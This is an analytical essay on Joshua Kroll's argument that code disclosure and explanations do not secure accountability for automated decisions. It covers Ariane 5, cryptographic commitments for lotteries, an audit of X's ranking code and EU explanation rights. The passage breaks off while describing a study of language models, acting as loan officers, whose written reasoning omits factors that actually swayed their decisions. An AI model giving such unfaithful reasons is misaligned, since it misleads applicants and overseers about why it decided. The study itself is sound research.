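# Joshua A. Kroll on the limits of transparency and explanation in AI governance

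## What Kroll means by accountability

Joshua A. Kroll is a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School who writes about how institutions can govern software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, audit a taxpayer or grant a visa. When such software goes wrong, critics usually ask for the code or an explanation of the decision. Kroll thinks both can help, but neither obliges anyone to answer for what the system did. He thinks accountability requires designers to build the system so that it leaves evidence outsiders can check. Its makers and operators must also keep records that tie its behaviour to human choices, and some authority needs the power to review those records and act on them.

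Kroll earned a PhD in computer science at Princeton, worked for two years on cryptography and security at the internet company Cloudflare, and helped create the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, according to the biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. Kroll develops the argument in four publications. The Princeton research led to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Kroll, Joanna Huey and five colleagues on how an authority can prove that it followed its own announced rules. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), which Kroll wrote at Berkeley, argues against the idea that some systems are impossible for anyone to understand. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), a chapter for an Oxford handbook on AI ethics, works out the concept of accountability, and Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) discusses the records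 that accountability requires in practice.

### Who answers, to whom, for what

In the handbook chapter, accountability is a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes, and the other can respond with praise, blame or penalties. A demand that "the algorithm be accountable" is therefore incomplete until somebody says who must answer, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is bad. A bank might answer to a regulator for discrimination, to its shareholders for loan losses and to an applicant for a mistake in her file, and it could satisfy the shareholders while failing the applicant. Kroll borrows from the public administration scholars Joseph Jabbra and Onkar Prasad Dwivedi a list of eight grounds on which people demand answers (moral, administrative, political, managerial, market, legal, professional, and the wishes of constituents) and thinks all eight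 arise with AI systems.

On Kroll's view, only a moral agent can bear responsibility, which means a human being or a constructed person such as a company, so the party that answers is never the machine. By contrast, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, cited in Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. In Kroll's terms, deleting a faulty program looks more like a repair, and it leaves open who answers for having run it.

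### Three senses and one credit score

People who call for accountability may mean any of three things, which Kroll labels accounting, responsibility and normative fidelity. In slides for a September 2020 seminar, *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Kroll attached each to a different level: accounting to a system's components, responsibility to whoever owns and controls the system, and fidelity to the system in its social setting. Lending, a recurring example in Kroll's work, illustrates the difference. Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant and the bank turns her down.

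Accounting means keeping records of what the system did so that somebody can review it later. A reviewer would want to know which data the software received, what score it produced, and whether anyone has altered the log since. Kroll asks for records that are faithful to what happened and that stay intact until the review. The overseer, and anyone who relies on the overseer, must also be able to verify this. If a bank can fake its compliance, the review is "no oversight at all". The log need not capture every internal cause, just as bureaucracies rely on selective reasons at a useful level of detail and don't record what happens in a loan officer's brain. But even a perfect log does little for a loan applicant unless somebody reads it and acts on it.

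Responsibility ties a loan refusal to a person or an organisation. Kroll says the tie can rest on their having caused the outcome, been at fault, or had a duty. His 2018 paper uses the example of a model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll says that clothing may well track income, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a competent validation process should reject such a model. The log could accurately record the applicant's shabby coat and its effect on her score, but finding out who approved the model, and whether they could have acted otherwise, would take a different inquiry.

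Normative fidelity concerns whether the whole arrangement matches the norms that ought to govern it. For the credit score, this means asking whether the distribution of risk it produces is morally and politically acceptable. Engineers tend to take "correct" to mean faithful to a specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. Kroll also wants to ask whether the specification was right. This can be hard to answer even with full records and a named manager. Suppose a system gives members of a minority group lower scores than their real credit risk warrants. Kroll warns that simply raising the group's scores might steer loans to its unqualified members, increase defaults and leave the community worse off.

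### The rocket whose fault everyone knew

The handbook chapter opens with a rocket failure that did not involve AI. On 4 June 1996, the European Space Agency's new launcher, Ariane 5, veered off course less than a minute into its first flight, broke up and exploded. Kroll puts the direct losses at about $370 million.

The independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board took about five weeks to find out why the rocket failed. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, the number was too big to fit, and the unit shut itself down. The backup, running identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and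 swung the nozzles fully to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The faulty routine served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where the number could never grow so large, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board reproduced the sequence in simulation, read the memory of the recovered units, and considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt".

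Yet nobody held any individual, or any part of the development team, directly responsible. The board's account of the decisions helps explain why. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error but protected only four, to meet an 80% cap on the computer's workload. Project partners at several contractual levels jointly made that choice and agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. In 1992 the programme also dropped the real units from its full-flight simulations. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving three variables unprotected, and thought the volume of other documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, "though not deliberately". Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have caught the problem, but each was looking at their own part. Kroll, citing the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum,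 treats this as a case of "many hands".

Kroll concludes that knowing how a system failed, even down to a single line of code, does not settle who must answer for the failure. I think the case supports this, though less cleanly than the chapter's opening suggests. The board was asked to examine causes, tests and corrective measures, not to assign blame, so the lack of a named culprit is weak evidence that none existed. Kroll also concedes in a footnote that the outcome was "not necessarily a failure" of accountability, because the European Space Agency was certainly responsible and could blame the whole development organisation in ways that changed engineering practice.

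Kroll suggests that clearer lines of responsibility would probably have led to more simulation before the flight, and so to the discovery of the fault. This is a guess, since the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered the arguments for leaving the real units out of the simulations technically valid, if risky, and a single accountable manager might have accepted them too. But the board's last recommendation was for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners, which is close to Kroll's diagnosis. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) covered software, testing, information flow and coordination, but did not include naming an owner for the decisions that had gone wrong.

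Engineers disagreed about what kind of fault caused the Ariane failure. *The Ariane Flight Failure*, a critique of the board's findings, argues that the causes lay in the capture of the rocket's overall requirements and the design of its on-board computing system, not in software errors. This disagreement helps Kroll's case because one would hold the programmers and their supplier accountable for a software fault, but the people who ran the programme accountable for a fault in the requirements.

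### Transparency and liability

Transparency means making a system's existence, workings and reasons accessible to people outside it. Disclosure, which means handing over code, data or documents, is one way to achieve it. The Ariane inquiry was transparent in that anyone could read how the rocket had failed, but reading it gave nobody the standing to demand an answer from the partners who had made the decisions. Kroll therefore values transparency as a tool, useful to the extent that it helps overseers, affected people or the public establish something they need to know. He had pointed out two years earlier that even good audit data may change nothing if the authorities who hold it fail to act.

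Liability is a debt owed to someone who has suffered harm. The European Space Agency clearly had to bear the cost of the lost rocket, and would have owed compensation if the debris had hurt anyone, even though it remained unclear who inside the programme was accountable. Software vendors, by contrast, often disclaim liability. A bank that buys a scoring model on such terms may be unable to control the model's behaviour or recover any money from its maker. Kroll grants that the threat of paying damages can push people to remain answerable, but liability is a poor substitute for accountability because a company can pay a claim without explaining why the harm happened.

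### Why review cases instead of writing the rule first

Engineers prefer to settle the rule in advance. They write a specification, build to it, and check the result before it is used. Kroll has no objection to this method for bridges, but it breaks down where a rule is very complex, contested, or needs interpretation before anyone can apply it. Two examples are the requirements that consent be "informed" and that lenders treat applicants fairly. Fairness may be what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, meaning that people share the broad idea but disagreement about what it demands is part of the concept itself. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because the software extracts its rule from data, so legislators and engineers never get to debate the wording.

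Kroll's seminar slides illustrate the contrast between rules and standards with two ways of limiting who may become president. "At least 35 years old" is a rule, so a candidate's age settles the outcome, while "sufficiently mature" is a standard, so someone has to judge whether a candidate meets it.

For the second kind of case, Kroll proposes oversight, in which a designated authority reviews evidence of what happened and can impose consequences for what it finds. People who will never agree on a definition of fairness may still agree on who should hear complaints and how. Ordinary lawmaking offers a precedent. Kroll and colleagues observe that US legislators often leave statutes vague because they cannot get a majority for the details, cannot foresee every situation, or want to see what works, and that courts then fill the gaps one dispute at a time. They advised computer scientists to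 stop waiting for a complete specification and to build systems that are "reviewable, not just compliant".

The 2017 article acknowledges that this has drawbacks. A working program can't leave a question open the way a statute can, so some developer will have picked an answer, probably without knowing much about the policy. The software will apply that answer to everyone until somebody changes it. By the time a court hears the first complaint, there may be thousands of decisions to undo.

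Correcting a discriminatory algorithm's results after the fact may be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam over concerns about their racial impact. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an agency making such a correction could face the same objection, and that designing against discrimination from the start is safer. So although Kroll prefers case-by-case review, which can handle disputes that no rule anticipated, his own work implies that much of the protection still has to be built in beforehand.

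### Is "accountability" any clearer than "fairness"?

Kroll may seem to be replacing one vague word with another. Political scientists have complained about the word "accountability" for decades. Richard Mulgan asked in 2000 whether it had become an "ever-expanding concept", and Kroll quotes Mark Bovens, Thomas Schillemans and Robert Goodin, who found people using it as a synonym for good governance, equity, democracy, efficiency and much else. Computer scientists are hardly more consistent. One definition collected in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) is about making data leaks easy to trace so that they can be punished by law. Another formally ties accountability to verifiability, which means that outsiders can check a claim about a system without trusting its operator.

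Lechterman develops this objection most fully. Some of the trouble is confusion, as in the old argument over the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Kroll's definition can handle this, because most of the disagreement disappears once each side says to whom the Bank should answer. Lechterman's deeper objection is harder to meet. Accountability involves checking whether people have complied with a standard, not deciding what the standard should be, so officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable.

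Kroll accepts that the word "accountability" is loose but defends it as practical. He argues that nobody knows how to build "fair" into a machine or how to tell when they have succeeded, but people can name who must answer for the machine, make them keep records, and judge their conduct case by case. The slides read, "Values are ideals. Accountability is achievable." Lechterman concedes much of this, accepting that records and impact assessments help people discover problems and refine their standards while they still disagree, and that nobody needs a finished theory of justice to recognise a violation of basic human rights.

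A regulator with flawless records of every loan decision still needs some view of what counts as unfair, and Kroll leaves that view to existing political and legal institutions. This answer offers little where those institutions are bad. The chapter presents accountability as the practical option, but there is some tension over how practical it is. Kroll calls it "straightforwardly achievable" in the middle of the chapter, but near the end he describes how to put the tools into practice, in a way that demonstrably supports accountability, as an open research question.

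## Why publishing code or models does not prove how a decision was made

People who distrust an automated decision most often propose publishing the program. In their 2017 article, Kroll and colleagues argue that publication is not enough to show how a decision was made, is often unnecessary, and sometimes does harm. Their argument covers both source code (the instructions programmers write) and trained models (the numerical rules that machine-learning software extracts from data).

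### What a reader of the code cannot find out

Code is hard to read, even for motivated experts. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error in software that anyone could inspect. It passed an open review and went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial bug-finding tools missed it. Heartbleed was accidental, but some programmers compete in an annual contest to write malicious code that looks innocent to a careful reader.

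Even experts cannot always determine from a program's code how it will behave. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no general method can determine, for every lending program, whether it would ever refuse a qualified applicant. Testing doesn't solve this problem, because a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs.

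The theorem rules out only a single method that works on all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, and researchers have verified entire operating systems this way. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should build a system so that somebody can prove the important facts about it, because otherwise an outsider who receives the finished code may find those facts impossible to prove.

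With machine learning, the published code may contain only the training method and not the decision rule. Publishing the trained model as well discloses the rule, but possibly in a form that no human can explain. If the system keeps learning from each new case, the published version is also obsolete as soon as it appears.

Even if the published code is short, clear and complete, a refused loan applicant can't tell whether the bank ran that program on her file. Other software on the same machine can change how a program behaves, and an operator can rewrite the log afterwards. Election officials in many US jurisdictions have run updated, uncertified voting software instead of the certified version. The difficulty of verifying which program ran is the strongest part of the argument, since it would remain even if every applicant were an expert programmer. *Seeing without knowing*, a parallel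 critique that lists ten limitations of the transparency ideal, likewise questions whether seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works.

### When secrecy has a purpose

Publishing a rule can also defeat its purpose. If a tax agency announces which entries on a return it treats as signs of fraud, cheats will change those entries and the signs will stop working. Kroll and colleagues say such gaming is a serious threat where the signs are easy to alter, but much less so for something like annual income. They also raise concerns about privacy, because a credit decision rests on financial records that the law may forbid a lender to release, and about trade secrets such as the lender's underwriting formula.

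These arguments against full public disclosure have much less force against disclosure to a judge under seal, and the article accepts that courts should be able to compel disclosure. It also suggests that lawmakers could require operators who decline to use the technical tools described below to open their code and inputs, at least to courts.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because people can verify particular facts about a process that stays secret. Courts already decide cases without classified files, sealed juvenile records and illegally obtained evidence. Cryptographers have a more exact way to limit what is revealed. In their textbook example, a protocol tells two millionaires which of them is richer without either learning how much the other has.

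### A lottery that the operator can run again

Suppose a lottery operator publishes the whole program, which gets fresh random numbers from the computer, shuffles the entrants, and takes the winners from the top of the list. The operator's nephew has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning any one run. The operator runs the program in private and, whenever the nephew loses, throws the result away and runs it again.

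Over a thousand runs, the nephew wins at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over five thousand runs, which a computer can finish in minutes, the probability passes 99%. The operator then announces a run that the nephew won. Anyone who studies the code will correctly conclude that it is fair and that it could have produced this result.

Real lotteries have had similar problems. An Iowa court sentenced an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association who had installed software on the machine that controlled the draw and used the information it gathered to buy winning tickets.

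Kroll and colleagues close the gap with three tools that cryptographers had already developed. The first is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The operator runs a standard calculation on a file to produce a short string, which he publishes, and an opening key, which he keeps. Nobody can work out the file from the string. But if the operator later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string, and he cannot feasibly find a different file that would also match. Before the draw, our lottery operator commits to the program and to the list of entrants, in a fixed order.

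The second tool is a fair random seed. Programmers can rewrite any program that uses random numbers to compute them all from one small starting value, the seed. The same seed always gives the same shuffle, so the operator gains nothing by running the program again. He could still try different seeds until he found one he liked, so the seed has to come from somewhere he doesn't control. The article's suggestions include dice or numbered balls at a public ceremony, a government laboratory that broadcasts random numbers, and contributions from several parties who distrust each other, where one honest contribution is enough to make the result unpredictable. If the operator contributes a number himself, he must commit to it before he sees the others. The order of the entrants matters too, because an operator who already knew the seed could move his nephew to a winning position.

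The third is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden material. The operator publishes a proof that running the committed program on the committed entrants and seed gives the committed list of winners. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the program or the entrants' names.

With commitments alone, an operator could also publish a string that matches no real program and refuse to open it when a court asked. The court could punish him and assume the worst, but it wouldn't know what he had done. A valid proof rules out such a string from the start. The nephew's chance is then back to 1 in 1,000, provided the list of entrants is genuine.

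### Redesigning the US visa lottery

The article applies this to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The department sorts applicants into six regions by country of birth and puts each region's applicants in random order. It uses a formula in the statute to determine how many applicants to take from the top of each list, and officials then screen these winners for eligibility.

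Some visa lottery applicants suspect that the US government picks its favourites. This suspicion can endanger winners, because people at home may treat a visa as evidence that they secretly work for American agencies. The State Department had also announced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery after programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the software would not have solved either problem. It appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same winners. Publishing the applications would have exposed people who did not want anyone to know they had applied. Replacing their names with record numbers would not have helped much, because an official could have waited for the draw and then assigned a winning number to a friend.

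In the redesign, the State Department publishes a commitment to its source code in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, long before any draw. It also commits to the data in every application. The random seed combines a value from a public ceremony or independent organisations, a value the department fixed in advance, and something unique to each application. After the draw, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners. An auditor separately checks that the software does what the statute requires. A winner could then show a sceptic that the department could not have chosen her.

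The weak point is the list of applications, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An official could add fake entries and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone he liked. The proof would still be valid, because it starts from whatever list the department committed to. Researchers on secure voting have methods for detecting such entries, but Kroll and colleagues call the problem "technically nontrivial" and do not give a full technical analysis of the redesign in the article.

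### Following a bad rule faithfully

The redesign would secure procedural regularity, meaning that every case was decided under the same announced rules, consistently applied. The article breaks this into four conditions. The operator used the same rule for each decision, had fixed and recorded that rule before knowing whom it would affect, can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, and could not control any random inputs.

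None of these conditions requires the rule to be good, and the authors say so. The lender whose model rewards well-dressed borrowers could commit to that model, apply it identically to everyone, and publish a valid proof for each refusal. Such a proof would expose an official who plays favourites but would not help applicants whom the rule itself treats badly.

The same tools also let an operator prove that a credit score would have been the same with the applicant's recorded sex reversed, or that the program never used a particular piece of data. But someone first has to choose which property to prove, and an obvious choice may miss the problem. The article gives job tenure as an example of a proxy for sex, since it tends to be lower for women because some leave work to have children. A hiring program that relies on tenure could pass the reversal test while disadvantaging women.

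### Kaminski's defence of transparency

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks critics have been unfair to transparency. In *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability*, Kaminski (2020) accuses them of attacking its usefulness and then weakening it by accepting corporate secrecy exceptions that keep the useful information from getting out. The charge fits the 2017 article fairly well. The article says source code would teach readers little, and a few lines later it lists trade secrets among the reasons to withhold information.

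On this view, disclosure has a poor record partly because of the exceptions made to it. If an agency releases a program with the important parts missing, that doesn't show that transparency fails, and the sensible response would be to allow fewer gaps. The gaps can be large in government systems because, as *Transparency's AI Problem* points out, agencies often buy their AI tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder for the public to learn what the government is doing.

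In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) separates three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms: respect for the people affected, the legitimacy of the reasoning behind a decision, and the prevention of harms such as error and bias. Regulators and companies might prevent such harms by working together, but Kaminski argues that even this cooperation will fail without some accountability to the public and to the people with a stake in the outcome. The concern about legitimacy is the most difficult for Kroll, because a zero-knowledge proof can assure an applicant that the bank followed its secret formula but doesn't let her judge whether the formula makes sense.

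Kroll's claim that disclosure is insufficient still holds. The lottery operator's trick works even when all the code is public and there are no exceptions for secrecy. A rule about random seeds would prevent it, but stronger disclosure law would not.

The claim that disclosure is often unnecessary holds only for checking whether an operator followed a fixed rule. The visa lottery makes the claim look broader because Congress wrote the lottery's rule into a public statute, so citizens can already argue about its merits. If a bank's formula is secret, someone outside the bank has to see it, or at least good evidence of its effects, before anyone can argue about it. Concerns about gaming, privacy and trade secrets are still reasons to limit who sees what, but a company that profits from secrecy is a poor judge of how much secrecy it needs.

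The case for letting outsiders see the rule is stronger when a government makes the decision. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman point out that such decisions can be especially important and that elected governments have special duties of accountability.

### What X's published code revealed

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually good test case. When it first published much of its recommendation software in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision backwards until they found its source or could follow it no further in the published code. They used Anthropic's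 Claude models to help follow references between files, and checked every claim about the code themselves. The size of the code would have been a serious obstacle in 2017, but it was not what stopped them.

X's code releases did reveal a good deal about how it ranks posts. The main ranking pipeline drops any post more than 48 hours old. The first release in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. Those boosts are gone, although the checkmark still feeds into the ranking model. The code can also have Grok, X's language model, label the political leaning of each post. A comment in the code describes the label as for metrics only, and nothing in the release uses it for ranking. But the software can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each viewer, if X turns on that logging.

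Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's published code where they could trace the ranking no further. The release contains 30 weights that determine how much actions such as a like or a reply count towards a post's score, but all 30 are set to zero and the real values are held elsewhere. The ranking models and Grok's instructions for identifying spam are also missing. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore see that the checkmark enters the ranking, but not whether it raises or lowers a post's score. They also found 36 references to missing settings in code left over from 2023. The current system never reaches that code, but a less careful reader might have reported it as still in use.

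Kaminski could fairly reply that X had weakened this disclosure. X withheld the weights, so the audit cannot show that a complete release would have failed too. But two of the audit's difficulties would remain even with a complete release. Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, a point for which Bekavac and Mayer cite the 2017 article. Grok may also label the same post differently on a second run, so publishing its prompts and weights would not let an auditor reproduce the labels.

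The audit also partly supports Kaminski, because even a partial release revealed a political label that users had not heard about. The release also let the auditors list precisely what researchers should request under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to data that large platforms keep private. The audit does not cover the rewritten version of the software that X published in January 2026.

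### Could X prove what it ran?

In principle, X could use Kroll's method by committing to its ranking model and real weights each time it changed them. Grok's inconsistency would not necessarily prevent this, because X stores one label per post and could commit to that label as an input. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed model, weights and labels produced a particular ranking.

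Kroll and colleagues note that modern proof techniques can handle any code but can be inefficient for some uses. Producing a proof takes much more computing than running the program, and the burden grows with the size of the model, so large models are demanding. Kroll and colleagues accept that anyone who writes a requirement for such proofs into policy has to weigh this burden.

A bank could probably handle the computation needed for these proofs, since a loan decision can wait and its scoring model is likely to be much smaller than X's. Proving every ranking would probably be impractical for X, because its software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts whenever a user opens the main timeline. But once X has published its commitments, it can't change the model or the inputs unnoticed. It could therefore wait and prove only the few rankings that a regulator or a user challenged, though somebody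 would still need the authority to demand those proofs.

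## Why explaining individual decisions does not make a system accountable

A person refused a loan is more likely to ask why than to ask for proof that the bank followed its own rule. Many laws and proposals try to address that question through post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of why a system gave a particular output, produced after the fact. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll argues that this remedy is weak and that it stems from a mistaken fear that nobody can understand some systems.

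### The fallacy of inscrutability

Kroll disputes the claim that some systems are inscrutable, meaning that nobody can understand why they behave as they do. His argument starts from the fact that people build software for a purpose. A bank wants its scoring model to predict who will repay, and somebody chose the data, decided what would count as success, and judged the model good enough to use. In Kroll's example of online advertising, it is hard to say why one person saw a particular ad at a particular moment, but ad companies keep spending on these systems because they measure clicks and profits and like the results.

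Outsiders can examine that judgement even if they can't follow the model's arithmetic. They can ask what the bank tested and which errors it was willing to accept. If the bank trained a model on whatever data it had and never considered what the scores ought to capture, Kroll would call this malpractice. He points out that doctors must meet a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome. He concludes that opacity comes from the choices of the people who control a system and from their power over everyone else, and that it is a "category error" to call the technology itself inscrutable.

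The premises support only part of this conclusion. They show that no system in use is a complete mystery, since somebody had a reason to use it. But that reason may be only that defaults fell last year, and the argument does not rule out that a model is also hard to understand because it is complicated. Kroll partly concedes this when he writes that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of their mechanism, but he then calls the barrier "illusory" because somebody chose to use them.

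### Two ways to understand a system

Kroll takes the terms "intensional" and "extensional" from formal logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives the rule for belonging to it, such as "positive even numbers below ten", while an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a computer system means knowing its goals, its requirements and why its designers chose that design over others. Extensional understanding comes from looking at the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

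For the intensional route, Kroll wants outsiders to be able to ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and whether a bad outcome came from this particular design or would have followed from any design. Aircraft engineers can answer such questions because they begin with properties that must always hold. For example, the pilot's control must always move the correct surface on the wing, so that surface may need several actuators in case one fails. Makers of safety-critical software also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Ordinary software companies often keep far fewer records, but even their tests show what the programmers thought the software should do.

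People outside the company usually can't get the design documents, so they may have to measure the system's behaviour instead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions. It found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Other researchers showed that this disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates and the design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Outsiders could therefore find the disparity by measurement and explain it from the design, without an explanation of any single defendant's score. Kroll accepts, however, that no audit is guaranteed to uncover everything a program does.

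### 950 accurate letters

Kroll has several objections to relying on explanations of single decisions. An explanation may be a "just-so" story that sounds right but gives people a false picture of the system. Systems also produce explanations for their wrong answers, and because people tend to believe machines (automation bias), a plausible explanation can make them more likely to accept an error. An explanation of one decision also does not show how the system treats groups.

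Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a lender, which approves 700 from the first group (70%) and 350 from the second (35%). The lender sends each of the 950 rejected applicants a letter giving the true reason for the refusal, for example that the applicant's debts exceeded 40% of her income. No applicant can learn from her letter that the lender approved the first group at twice the rate of the second.

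Collecting all the letters would not be enough either, because they leave out the people the lender approved. If the second group had submitted 4,000 applications, the same 650 refusals would mean a refusal rate of about 16%, well below the first group's 30%. An investigator needs the totals for each group, which only the lender is likely to have. Even the totals wouldn't settle whether the lender discriminated, since the groups may differ in debt or income. The investigator would also have to ask why the lender chose the 40% limit, whether it predicts repayment, and whether the lender considered a rule that would produce a smaller gap in refusal rates between the groups.

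### The right to explanation in European law

Lawyers have debated whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right to explanation since before it took effect in 2018. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The regulation's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but the preamble is not legally binding. Under the binding articles, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and her coauthors read as a general description of how the system works, not the reasons for a particular decision.

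Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least let her exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can neatly separate explaining the system from explaining the decision. A person who knows how a model works and what data it received about her can often work out why it gave her the result it did.

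In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, later took a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely sending her an algorithm would not be enough, and Kroll takes the same view of source code. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

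The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person has this right if an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, explain that legislators deliberately made this right wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which many lawyers thought did not apply if a human had reviewed the case. Credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use, but systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide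 the same right, so many refused borrowers will still depend on the GDPR.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use for now. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The more natural reading is that an applicant has to wait until then, because the right depends on a classification that does not yet apply. She could still argue that the list of high-risk uses already exists and that a court can read it. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally not cover a system already in use before that date unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

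### What a refused customer can do with an explanation

The best argument for the right to an explanation is that it lets a person contest a decision. If one of the 950 letters cites an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant will spot the error at once, but the lender may never notice it, and an audit of approval rates would almost certainly miss it. The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise holds that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

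Kroll's paper recognises the refusal notices that US credit law requires, and the GDPR's rights to see and correct one's data, as ways of reviewing a system's outputs. But he goes too far in saying that a right to explanation fails to provide "individual understanding of particular decisions". A customer who learns that she would have got the contract without a €2,000 debt understands something important about the refusal. She can pay the debt, or show that it isn't hers.

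But she can't tell whether the debt was the real reason. She also can't find out how the firm treats other people, or make it change a rule that is accurate about her but still unfair. Kroll's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on this right alone, but a much weaker reason not to grant it.

### Selbst and Barocas on strange rules

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas addressed the same problem in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), a year after Barocas co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms* with Kroll. Selbst and Barocas think people who ask for explanations conflate two complaints. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why the factors in them should matter.

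Suppose a lender's entire model is "approve anyone who charges their phone overnight". The rule is easy to understand, but an applicant who receives a perfect explanation of it will still want to know what her phone has to do with repaying a loan. Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually judge an explanation by intuition. For example, they accept income as a reason and reject race. When a statistical pattern is real but strange, people can't easily judge it by intuition, and a more detailed description of the model won't help. Selbst and Barocas therefore want companies to document how they developed a model and the reasons for their choices, so that others can judge whether those choices were justified.

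Kroll asks for almost the same documents as Selbst and Barocas. He makes a similar point with his example of the well-dressed borrower, since anyone can understand a rule that favours good clothes and still think a lender should not use it. But Selbst and Barocas consider inscrutability a real property of some models, one that would remain even if the company published everything and employed only experts. Kroll disagrees, and thinks the word wrongly blames the model for a failure of the people who control it. This disagreement makes little practical difference when a bank could easily have used a simpler model, but it matters more when the model is a huge neural network and its own makers can't say why it ranks one applicant above another.

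### Do models give their real reasons?

Large language models make explanations easy to produce, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. A lender could copy that reasoning into a refusal letter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasoning includes the factors that influenced the decision. They had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each attribute tested, another model wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers looked for attributes that shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount but appeared as a stated reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

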